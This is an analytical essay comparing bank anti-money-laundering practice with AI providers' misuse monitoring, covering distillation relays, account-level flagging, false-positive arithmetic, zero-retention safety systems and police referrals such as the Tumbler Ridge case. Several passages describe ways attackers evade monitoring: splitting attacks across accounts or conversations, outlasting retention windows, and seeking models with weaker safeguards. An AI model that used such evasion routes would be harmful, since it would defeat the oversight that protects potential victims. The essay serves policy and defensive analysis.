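Company-formation agents and relay operators both make money from customers they know little about. Agents charge a fee for each company they form. Some relay operators charge people for access to Claude, then also sell the saved conversations to AI companies. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such conversations. Income from selling the conversations would let a relay offer cheaper access, or stay in business after a ban that would otherwise ruin it.

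MiniMax built its own relay through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The relay offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this selection as evidence that MiniMax set up the relay to harvest conversations.

The big difference is that governments can regulate most company-formation agents if they choose to. *Global Shell Games* suggests that agents are more careful when they hear about an authority that might take action against them. In the US sample, 11.1% of baseline emails brought an offer to form a company without ID. Telling agents about the international rule made no clear difference, but when the email mentioned that the US tax authority enforces disclosure, the figure fell to 7.6%. Outside the United States, mentioning penalties from the Financial Action Task Force had no clear effect.

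A relay in China has much less reason to fear American authorities, so an AI provider has to raise the cost of new accounts mostly by itself. Anthropic hasn't published what fraudulent accounts cost, so this rough calculation uses invented prices. Suppose Alibaba's 151 million exchanges took 10,000 accounts at $100 each. The accounts would cost $1 million, or less than a cent per exchange. At $1,000 each, they would cost $10 million, or about 7 cents per exchange, which a company of Alibaba's size could probably still afford. If Anthropic instead caught every $100 account after 100 exchanges, the campaign would need about 1.5 million accounts and cost $151 million.

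Catching accounts quickly can therefore do more than making each one expensive, at least against someone who needs millions of answers. Neither measure does much against a person who wants help with a single attack. Someone who needs 300 exchanges and is banned after every 100 would have to buy only three accounts, for $300. Sun and colleagues suggested a cost for creating identities as one defence against attacks split across accounts, but that cost would have to be very high to stop an attack that needs only a handful of them. A thorough check, such as the year of verifiable work that some security firms have to show, comes much closer to imposing such a cost than a passport scan does.

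Anthropic had not seen any distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which only vetted customers can use. This is encouraging, though a company that needs millions of answers would have little use for an account on a small, closely watched programme.

A provider can also make its answers less valuable to a hidden user. Claude now summarises its reasoning before it responds, so copied conversations are less useful for training. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable 5, but gave up after the model's cyber safeguards degraded the attempt. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker.

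## Monitoring accounts over time and the arithmetic of false positives

A provider can ban a fraudulent account after 100 exchanges only if it has noticed by then that something is wrong. An identity check at sign-up can't reveal that, so the provider has to monitor what the account does. Banks have monitored their customers this way for decades, and most of their alerts are false positives.

### From an alert to a decision

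The importer of laboratory equipment told its bank to expect about $200,000 a month from universities. The bank's software checks the importer's payments with rules, scores or both. A rule is a fixed condition, such as several cash deposits of just under $10,000 in one week. US banks generally have to report cash deposits above $10,000, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), so people who want to avoid a report split a large sum into smaller deposits, which bankers call structuring. A score combines many weaker signs, such as a new foreign supplier and a sudden rise in payments, and the software raises an alert when the total passes a threshold.

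An analyst then compares the alert with the customer's file. A new contract with a hospital may explain the extra money, in which case the analyst closes the alert. If nothing explains it, the alert becomes a case. An investigator goes through months of payments, looks up the people who sent or received them, and may ask the importer for invoices. The bank then decides whether to close the case, send the authorities a suspicious activity report (SAR), drop the customer, or both send a report and drop the customer.

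The investigation behind a suspicious activity report (SAR) can take days. In a 2024 survey of banks, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, found that each SAR took 21.41 hours on average, about ten times the government's estimate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*. The institute has an interest in reporting a high figure, but filling in the form is clearly only a small part of the job.

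AI companies use a classifier to flag individual requests, then add up the flags across an account's sessions. They can also add up flags across accounts that seem to be linked, for instance because the accounts log in from the same infrastructure. Investigators then look at the accounts that stand out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes this process for a group of accounts that Anthropic banned. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had identified the accounts, and the team then summarized what each one had done and listed the attack techniques in each summary.

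A provider has to add up an account's flags because each request is another chance for a false flag. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, the share of real traffic that the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused. A harmless user who sends 1,000 requests has a 39% chance of getting at least one flag (1 − 0.9995^1000). If the provider looks only at accounts with five or more flags, the chance that this user is included falls to about 0.02%.

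This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are random, but many of them depend on the subject of the request. If a virologist's work sets off the classifier once in every ten requests, they will have about five flags after 50 requests. Adding up flags therefore protects users who were flagged by chance, but it makes the virologist look more suspicious over time.

### Why most alarms are false

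A short formula shows how badly a low base rate hurts even an accurate monitor. Its precision depends on the detection rate *s* (the share of malicious accounts it flags), the false positive rate *f* (the share of harmless accounts it flags) and the base rate *b*:

precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

The numerator is the share of accounts that are both malicious and flagged, and the denominator is the share of accounts that are flagged.

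Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and its monitor flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 malicious accounts and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90/10,090, or about 0.9%, which means about one flagged account in 112 is malicious.

Even if the monitor caught the last ten attackers, its precision would still be only 1%. The false positive rate affects precision far more. For half of the flagged accounts to be malicious, the monitor could flag only about one in every 111,000 harmless accounts.

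Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on what the provider does with the flags. If it banned every flagged account, it would shut out 10,000 innocent customers to stop 90 attackers. If it spent ten minutes reviewing each one, the work would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year for one person. That seems a very reasonable amount of work to find 90 attackers. But if each review took as long as a bank spends on a SAR, the work would take more than 100 people a full year.

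A quick second review can therefore make a weak first alarm useful. Suppose an analyst recognises 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The result depends on whether the analyst's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. The last row of the table shows the result if they aren't, and the analyst wrongly flags 20% of the harmless accounts that the monitor flagged.

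| Stage | Malicious accounts left | Harmless accounts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| With an independent review | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| With a review that shares many of the monitor's errors | 81 | 2,000 | 3.9% |

The last row is probably closer to normal practice. The analyst reads the same conversation as the classifier, and a vaccine researcher's questions can look alarming to both. If the analyst starts from a summary of the flagged requests, the summary leaves out most of the ordinary work that might have cleared the account. An analyst who has just closed 100 false alarms may also expect the next alarm to be false and miss a real attacker.

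For a review to be more independent, the analyst needs evidence that doesn't depend on how dangerous the text looks. For example, a university can confirm that the user works in a vaccine laboratory, or login records can connect the account to others that the provider has banned.

### What banks and AI companies have found

The largest public count of bank alerts comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 of its members. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. They employed more than 14,000 people to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. At banks that tracked the type of alert, 18% of alerts concerned structuring.

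The share of alerts that were true could be higher than 4%, because one SAR can cover several alerts, or lower, because a SAR records a suspicion, not a proven crime. Law enforcement followed up on a median of only 4% of SARs. No one knows how many of the closed alerts concerned real money laundering.

Banks try to improve these odds by concentrating on risky customers. The 19 banks considered about 2.36 million customers high-risk, but filed SARs on a median of only roughly 6% of them.

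An AI provider could use the same approach. In the example above, suppose half of the 100 attackers were among the riskiest 100,000 accounts. Running the same monitor on only this group would flag 45 attackers and about 100 harmless accounts, a precision of 31%. But it would miss the 50 attackers outside the group. The real precision would probably be lower, because harmless users in a high-risk group, such as virologists and security testers, are the most likely to look like attackers.

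Sanctions screening, in which banks compare customers and payments with official lists of banned people and organisations, has an even lower base rate. The median share of true matches in the survey was 0.00004%, or about one in 2.5 million, and some banks found no true customer matches. More than 915 people worked on US sanctions compliance at these banks. The work may still be worthwhile, since a single payment to a terrorist group could do great harm, and screening may also deter people on the lists.

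Banks have little reason to cut the number of alerts. Greg Baer told the US Senate in January 2018 that examiners judge banks on things they can count, such as alerts and suspicious activity reports, without considering whether the bank has helped to catch anyone (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). Baer was speaking for the banks, but the complaint is plausible, because an examiner can more easily criticise a bank for ignoring a warning than for investigating too many. AI providers have more reason to limit false alarms, because they have no such examiners and false alarms annoy their paying customers.

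Machine learning can help. HSBC has reported that a system it developed with Google finds two to four times as much suspicious activity as its previous one, with 60% fewer false positives. If so, the bank gets five to ten times as many true alerts for each false one as before. But these are the bank's own figures, and "suspicious" again doesn't mean criminal. AI can also make reports easier to write, and one specialist quoted by Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to produce more SARs, but not necessarily better ones.

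AI companies publish much less about their false alarms than about the attackers they catch. Guru and colleagues studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These accounts had detailed enough records for the team to match 13,873 actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to write malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, moving from one machine to another inside a network the attacker has already entered.

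The team gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model helped, and the actual or potential damage. Risk formulas in cybersecurity traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so a beginner who accidentally creates a self-spreading attack program would still score above zero, despite having no bad intentions. This is a sensible way to decide which accounts deserve attention, but it means a high score isn't proof of malice.

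The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, particularly after breaking into a network, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The choice of accounts may also have affected the figures, since attackers who do more leave more detailed records. The team studied only accounts that Anthropic had banned, so the results don't measure how many attackers Anthropic missed or how many innocent users it investigated.

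Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is more useful as a guide to what a monitor should look for. In its data, the number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly (0.27) with its risk score. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20.

The highest-scoring account belonged to a state-sponsored espionage group. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It was so dangerous because the group had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques could easily have ranked this account alongside much less dangerous ones. It would have needed a record of the whole sequence to detect how the stages fit together.

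### When there is no record to monitor

TD Bank shows what can happen when a monitor doesn't cover most of a customer's activity. The bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024. According to the Justice Department, its automated monitoring left out 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. The bank excluded whole types of payment, including most cheques. It let through $670 million in illicit funds between 2019 and 2023 and received a $1.8 billion penalty, according to Newsworthyish's *The Business of Getting Paid*.

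A detection rate measured only on monitored transactions would have hidden this problem. If criminal money had been spread evenly across the bank's transactions, a monitor that caught 90% of the criminal money in the transactions it checked would have caught only about 7% of the total.

Zero data retention creates a smaller gap of the same kind, because the provider can't compare a request with later ones. An OpenAI manager gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either request could be routine, but together they might be signs of an attack.

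Customers have good reasons to want zero data retention. Unlike a bank's payment records, which show who paid whom and how much, prompts can contain a law firm's privileged documents or a company's source code. Some businesses also have legal duties to limit who sees this material, even if the provider's staff are trustworthy.

Anthropic initially put detection first. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026 applied even to customers with earlier agreements promising zero retention. Anthropic hoped to catch patterns such as an attacker sending hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt until one worked. In an August risk report, the company predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

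The following week, OpenAI said it would keep offering zero retention on its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule remains the default for the company's most capable models, apart from the temporary exception for eligible customers.

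Both new systems let software look for patterns across conversations without letting the provider's staff read them. The table compares the two systems with the 30-day rule.

| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations | Who can read a flagged conversation | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or its cloud partner | A small group of approved reviewers | The flagged conversation |
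| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's staff | No conversations |
| Private Safety Processing with zero retention | The customer | The customer's staff | The type and severity of the alert |

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. When it detects a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own storage. The monitoring is free, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* emphasises that the customer has to pay for the storage and find people to deal with the alerts.

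For many alerts, the customer's staff are probably the best reviewers. If the system flags an employee for probing a server, the company can check whether it hired or assigned that person to test the server. It can also ask an employee whether they sent a strange batch of requests or somebody stole their login key. A provider reading the same conversation usually lacks this independent evidence, which could clear many false positives quickly.

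The arrangement works badly if the customer is the attacker. A bank generally can't tell a customer that it has filed a SAR, because a warned criminal could move the money or destroy evidence. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alert goes straight to the customer. This helps a hospital whose key was stolen, but an attacker running a shell company would learn that they had been noticed. The same problem could arise inside an honest company if the person misusing Claude works on its security team. Limiting the system to eligible organisations reduces the risk from shell companies, so the system's safety depends partly on identity checks, which shell companies are designed to defeat.

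OpenAI gets more information from its system. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company receives a signal about the type of activity and can use it to decide whether to act against the customer. The rollout began on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide to the terms by the consultancy Convective. When a classifier flags a conversation for review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system writes an encrypted copy to the customer's storage, where the customer must keep it for 30 days.

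Sampling keeps the record small, but it could miss an attack made of harmless-looking pieces. If the classifier referred none of the pieces and the system sampled 10% of requests at random, it would have only a 1% chance of keeping both of any two given pieces. OpenAI could raise that chance by sampling more heavily from accounts it already had some reason to suspect.

A short record also limits what any of these systems can find. US banks generally have to keep their records for five years, so investigators can re-examine old payments when new evidence appears. Anthropic hasn't explained why it chose 30 days and, according to Help Net Security, hasn't said how long a period its new system examines. A patient attacker might spread the work over a longer period, although this would slow the attack.

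Customer-held records also make it harder to investigate an attack spread across several customers. Under either system, the provider's staff can't compare two customers' conversations to see whether they are part of the same project. They can still look for shared payment details or login infrastructure, since providers keep account and billing data separately from conversations.

If the signals aren't enough, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a given model. In one version, it keeps the customer's encrypted conversations on its own servers but generally excludes them from human review. In a stricter version, meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff can read conversations that a classifier has flagged. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, so it can't change an honest customer's terms secretly, but the notice also gives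 anyone misusing the model time to stop.

Appeals are difficult when the provider can't see the evidence. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals among the challenges for such systems. A company that OpenAI has wrongly flagged can choose to share the relevant conversations to clear its name. But if precision is near 1%, almost all flagged customers will be innocent, and they may have to hand over the conversations that zero data retention was meant to protect.

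## Reports to the authorities: how many are filed and what comes of them

Financial firms send the authorities millions of suspicious activity reports (SARs) a year and seldom learn what came of them. AI companies generally decide for themselves whether to call the police, and they do so far less often.

### How many reports financial firms file

US firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in the fiscal year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) cites another FinCEN count of 4.1 million for the calendar year, a record and 8% more than in 2024. The gap is too large for the dates alone to explain, so the two series shouldn't be mixed. The calendar-year count has more than doubled from about 1.8 million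 in 2015. Banks and credit unions filed just over half of the 2025 total, and most of the rest came from other businesses that handle money, such as transfer companies and casinos.

The UK's National Crime Agency received 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, about 85% of them from banks (IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026)). Ten years earlier it received about 382,000. The annual number peaked at roughly 901,000 in 2021–22, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

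### What investigators do with the reports

Two low figures dominate the argument over whether this reporting is worthwhile. The Bank Policy Institute found that a median of about 4% of its members' SARs drew any follow-up from law enforcement. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that investigators looked further into only about 10% of reports, a share that had not changed since 2006.

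The 4% figure counts only follow-up that banks know about, such as an investigator contacting them to ask for documents. A bank doesn't know when an investigator finds its report by searching a database. Suppose a bank reports the importer of laboratory equipment in 2026 and nobody responds. In 2029, an agent investigating one of the importer's suppliers searches for the supplier's name, finds the old report and learns of an account the agent hadn't known about. The report was useful, but the bank would probably still count it as ignored. In the UK, the National Crime Agency sends the most sensitive reports to investigators and makes most of the others available to police forces through a secure channel, but it doesn't routinely tell the firms what became of them.

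US agencies searched FinCEN's database 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025, by FinCEN's count. The database also holds other records, such as reports of large cash transactions. Agencies with their own direct connection ran 61.4 million of the searches, many of them presumably automated, so the total is a poor measure of how often a person learned anything. The Government Accountability Office surveyed investigative staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated in a 2020 report that 72% had used the database between 2015 and 2018. It also found that FinCEN had no written procedures for promoting the database to agencies without direct access.

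The best recent figures concern the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. In fiscal 2025, 88.6% of the cases they opened involved a main subject who appeared in at least one report in the database. But two-thirds of the cases involved a subject with an automatic report on a large cash transaction, which many honest shopkeepers also have. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a report, usually a SAR. The reports therefore seem to help investigators much more often with existing suspects than with finding new ones.

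At the FBI, 38.8% of active investigations into complex financial crime had links to SARs or cash reports, compared with 15.1% of those into international terrorism. Subjects of FBI investigations in five major crime programmes appeared in about 20,000 SARs that year, or 0.4% of all SARs filed. Other agencies also use SARs, so the share relevant to at least one agency must be higher, and it will grow as investigators search the same reports in later years.

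Reports can also be useful in bulk, because together they can show trends. In 2026, FinCEN analysed 67,540 reports from 2023 to 2025 that related to suspected human smuggling, and found that their number fell by 62% in 2025. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that suspicious activity reports contributed to 36% of the value of criminal assets that the authorities denied to their owners in 2022–23.

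Low follow-up is therefore weak evidence that the reports have little value. But the possibility of a later search can't justify every report, since that reason would apply equally to a report about anybody. Each report takes staff time and may put an innocent person in a police database.

### Takáts's "crying wolf" model

The economist Előd Takáts showed how extra reports can make enforcement worse in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank monitors its customers' transactions and decides which to report, and the government uses the reports to decide what to investigate. The bank is never certain which transactions are criminal. It knows more than the government but can't pass on everything it knows, so the government learns little from a report except that the bank was suspicious. The government also can't check afterwards how suspicious the bank really was. It fines the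 bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

A simplified version shows how the fine affects the bank's decision. Let *p* be the bank's estimate of the chance that a transaction is laundering, *c* the cost of filing a report, *d* the chance that the authorities later discover laundering the bank failed to report, and *F* the fine. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p·d·F*, so the bank reports when

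p > c / (d·F)

Suppose a report costs a bank $1,000 and unreported laundering has a 5% chance of being discovered. With a fine of $100,000, the bank reports transactions it thinks are more than 20% likely to be laundering. With a fine of $10 million, that threshold falls to 0.2%.

In theory, the lower threshold catches more criminals. For example, a bank might have 100 transactions that each have a 50% chance of being laundering and 10,000 that each have a 1% chance, while investigators can examine only 100 reports, which they pick at random.

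| Fine | Transactions reported | Laundering cases among them | Cases investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $10 million | 10,100 | 150 | 1 or 2 |

With the larger fine, the bank reports three times as many launderers, but investigators catch almost none. If the bank reported every transaction, its reports would give investigators no information about which ones to investigate.

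Takáts still recommends fines, because a bank that faces none has no reason to watch its customers. But he would keep them moderate and, less conventionally, charge banks a fee for each report. The fee raises *c*, so the bank doesn't report its weakest suspicions, while the fine still gives it a reason to look for strong ones. In the example, a fee of $99,000 would bring the threshold back to 20% even with the $10 million fine. A government seems very unlikely to charge a bank that much for reporting a suspected crime, but a much smaller fee would still stop the most trivial reports.

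As evidence, Takáts pointed to the United States in the years around 2001, when fines and reports rose but prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits Takáts's model, but the attacks of September 2001 also changed what investigators worked on. A few years of data from one country can't separate the two explanations.

Reports on cannabis businesses are a clearer example of filings that contain almost no suspicion. The drug is legal in many US states but illegal under federal law, so FinCEN expects banks to file a SAR on every cannabis business they serve. About 80% of these SARs record only that the customer is in the cannabis trade, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025). Banks file them because of a rule, not because they fear a fine. The reports also carry a standard label that lets investigators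 filter them out, so they do much less harm than Takáts's model would suggest.

The label points to the model's weakest assumption, that investigators pick reports at random. Real reports contain names, account numbers and a written explanation, which investigators use to choose what to read. For an agent who searches for a suspect by name, 10,000 extra reports do little harm, and one of them might be about the suspect. The model is most convincing where somebody has to read incoming reports to decide which new cases to open. The tax investigators' figures suggest that this use is less common, but it is the one that matters for a crime nobody else has noticed.

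### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

US regulators have started to make it safer for banks not to file. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators told banks that a deposit close to $10,000 isn't in itself a reason to file a SAR, and that they needn't document each decision not to file. In Takáts's terms, this lowers the expected penalty for a reasonable decision not to file, without charging anyone a fee. The guidance came too late to affect the fiscal 2025 count and could have affected only the last months of the calendar-year record. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* says that FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, but cheaper compliance doesn't necessarily mean more informative reports.

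The EU has concentrated on making reports uniform. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) began work in 2025 and has consulted on draft common standards for suspicious activity reports, according to AMLP Forum's *NCA issues latest edition of the SARs Reporter Booklet*. If every country's reports have the same fields, an investigator in Madrid can more easily search for a name that a bank reported in Vienna. That should make a large collection of reports more useful, though it gives banks no reason to report less.

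### What AI companies report

AI companies have one clear reporting duty in the United States. Like other online services, they must report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children any child sexual abuse material they discover. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports from January to June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Several reports can concern the same user or image, according to OpenAI's notes on the figures.

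Most other reporting is voluntary. US law allows a company to disclose a user's data in an emergency but doesn't require it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a catastrophe or a loss of control over a model, but a customer asking suspicious questions doesn't count as one. A provider that bans someone for trying to make a pathogen more dangerous generally doesn't have to report it.

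OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It filed child-safety reports at about 300 times that rate in the first half of the year. The legal duty to report child abuse material probably explains some of the difference, but abuse images are also much easier to recognise than a real intention to hurt someone. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the 200 referrals. Outsiders cannot judge whether 200 is too many or too few without knowing how many accounts OpenAI's staff reviewed or how many referrals were justified. OpenAI is due to begin regular reports in early 2027.

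Anthropic also appears to refer users to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026), the consultant Markus Brinsa counts two referrals within six weeks and finds no published threshold for making them.

A referral worked well in a Florida case. In spring 2026, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations, its reviewers passed them to the FBI, and the FBI gave them to the local sheriff about six days before his arrest. Detectives compared the chats with messages he had sent the woman directly. He pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation, according to AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account based on US press reports. The police could act because they had a named victim and evidence from outside the chat, both of which are usually missing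 when someone asks a suspicious question about a virus.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier but did not tell the police (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)). Her account went through the same automated flag, human review and ban as accounts flagged for biology or hacking.

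O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The company's software detected the account in June 2025, and reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning". The plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, citing The Wall Street Journal, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees saw the conversations and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

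After the police published her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account despite the ban. Its system for detecting returning users had missed the account.

O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, with help from mental health and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer them. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June. O’Leary wrote that work on the criteria began "several months" earlier, so they may have been in place before the shooting. If they were, reviewing earlier bans could have led to a referral in time, but the letter doesn't mention such a review.

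Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, and the one account that mattered is easy to pick out in hindsight. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many users OpenAI banned for similar conversations and never heard of again, which it has not said. Still, a low-priority report in June would have left the police a record to find later, which a ban known only to the company does not.

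OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In late October it announced that ChatGPT will be able to end chats with people who seem fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

Important parts of the June decision remain private. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, but OpenAI has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). The province has also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

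The federal government's main response is Bill C-34, which it introduced in June 2026. If a user says they intend to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, a large chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. It would also have to publish its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of such threats, along with statistics on how often it did so (Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026)). As introduced, the bill would therefore make companies disclose their reporting policy without requiring them to have one. Even if it had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI could lawfully have chosen not to notify the police.

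The bill isn't law yet. A parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

Critics worry about the penalties, which can reach the greater of $10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, and more for some offences. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that companies would have to scrutinise a vast number of lawful conversations to find the ones they must interrupt. Companies already scan conversations for misuse, so the bill might change less than the article suggests. The worry would be stronger if Parliament added a duty to report with the same penalties.

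### What a reporting duty would need

Over-reporting could be much worse among AI companies than among banks, because each report could cost them far less. The 21 hours or so that a bank spends on the average SAR may be wasteful, but they also act as a crude version of Takáts's fee, since nobody spends that long on a report without some reason for suspicion. An AI company could have a model write the report for perhaps $10. If failing to report a malicious account carried a 5% chance of discovery and a $10 million fine, the company would save money on average by reporting any account with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of being malicious.

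In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts, the company would report all of the roughly 10,000 accounts its monitor flagged, and probably many others. If the law applied only to accounts that still looked dangerous after an independent review, the authorities would get about 180 reports. If the review repeated the monitor's mistakes, they would get more than ten times as many reports, but these would not identify any more attackers. The quality of the review would therefore matter far more than the wording of the duty.

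A company that has to defend every missed case individually will report everyone. The penalty should therefore fall on a company that has no serious review process or ignores its own findings, not on one that investigated properly and reached the wrong conclusion. The due diligence defence in Bill C-34 works roughly this way. TD Bank would still have deserved its fine under such a rule, because it left most of its transactions unmonitored.

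Reports also have to reach someone who can use them. A local police officer can visit a man who has threatened his former girlfriend, but can't judge whether a question about viral surface proteins is normal for a vaccine laboratory. Reports about biology and cyberattacks would need to go to a specialist unit that can consult scientists and security services. The unit should tell companies which reports helped, at least in aggregate, because a company that never hears back can't learn where to set its threshold for reporting.

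Urgent threats need separate handling from vague suspicions. British firms can file a special report to request official consent before handling suspect money. They made 57,666 of these requests in the year to March 2025, about 7% of all reports, which led to 2,048 measures against assets. An AI company could similarly mark the few cases in which somebody's life may be in danger and send the rest to a database that investigators can search only when they have a reason. The database is harder to justify. It could have helped in a case like Tumbler Ridge, but it would also hold many innocent people's private conversations, and AppSo raises the concern that users who fear surveillance will hide the thoughts they most need help with. Storing an identity and a short description, with the conversation available only under a court order, would reduce that harm.

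Companies in different countries would need to know where to send a report. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wants companies to disclose who flags content, when they go to the police and how they handle referrals across borders. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a company in San Francisco was deciding whether to call the police in Canada, and O'Leary promised direct contacts with police forces there only after the shooting.

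The authorities could get some of the benefit without a flood of reports by asking providers about people they already suspect. US investigators can send the names of people they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering to almost 14,000 financial institutions through FinCEN. In fiscal 2025 they made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive matches. Because every search starts with a suspect, the base rate of real offenders is far higher than among customers in general. Governments can already ask OpenAI about individual users, and made 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. A joint channel to all the large AI providers would also show whether a suspect banned by one had moved to another. It would not have helped before the Tumbler Ridge shooting unless the police had already thought to ask about the shooter.

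## Contracts, bans and the customers wrongly shut out

Providers deal with most misuse by enforcing their contracts rather than calling the police. These contracts let them warn, restrict or ban customers who break the terms.

### What a contract can do that a filter cannot

A contract can allow an act for one customer and forbid it for another. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows a customer to look for flaws in a computer system only with the owner's permission. A request made with permission could read exactly the same as one made without it, so a classifier couldn't apply this rule. An investigator who later learns that the owner never agreed would have clear grounds for a ban.

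Terms can also cover what customers do with a model's answers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its models' answers to train a substitute for those models. The ban also covers people who only supply scores or training tasks, and answers collected for another purpose and later passed on. OpenAI's reason is that such training can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards.

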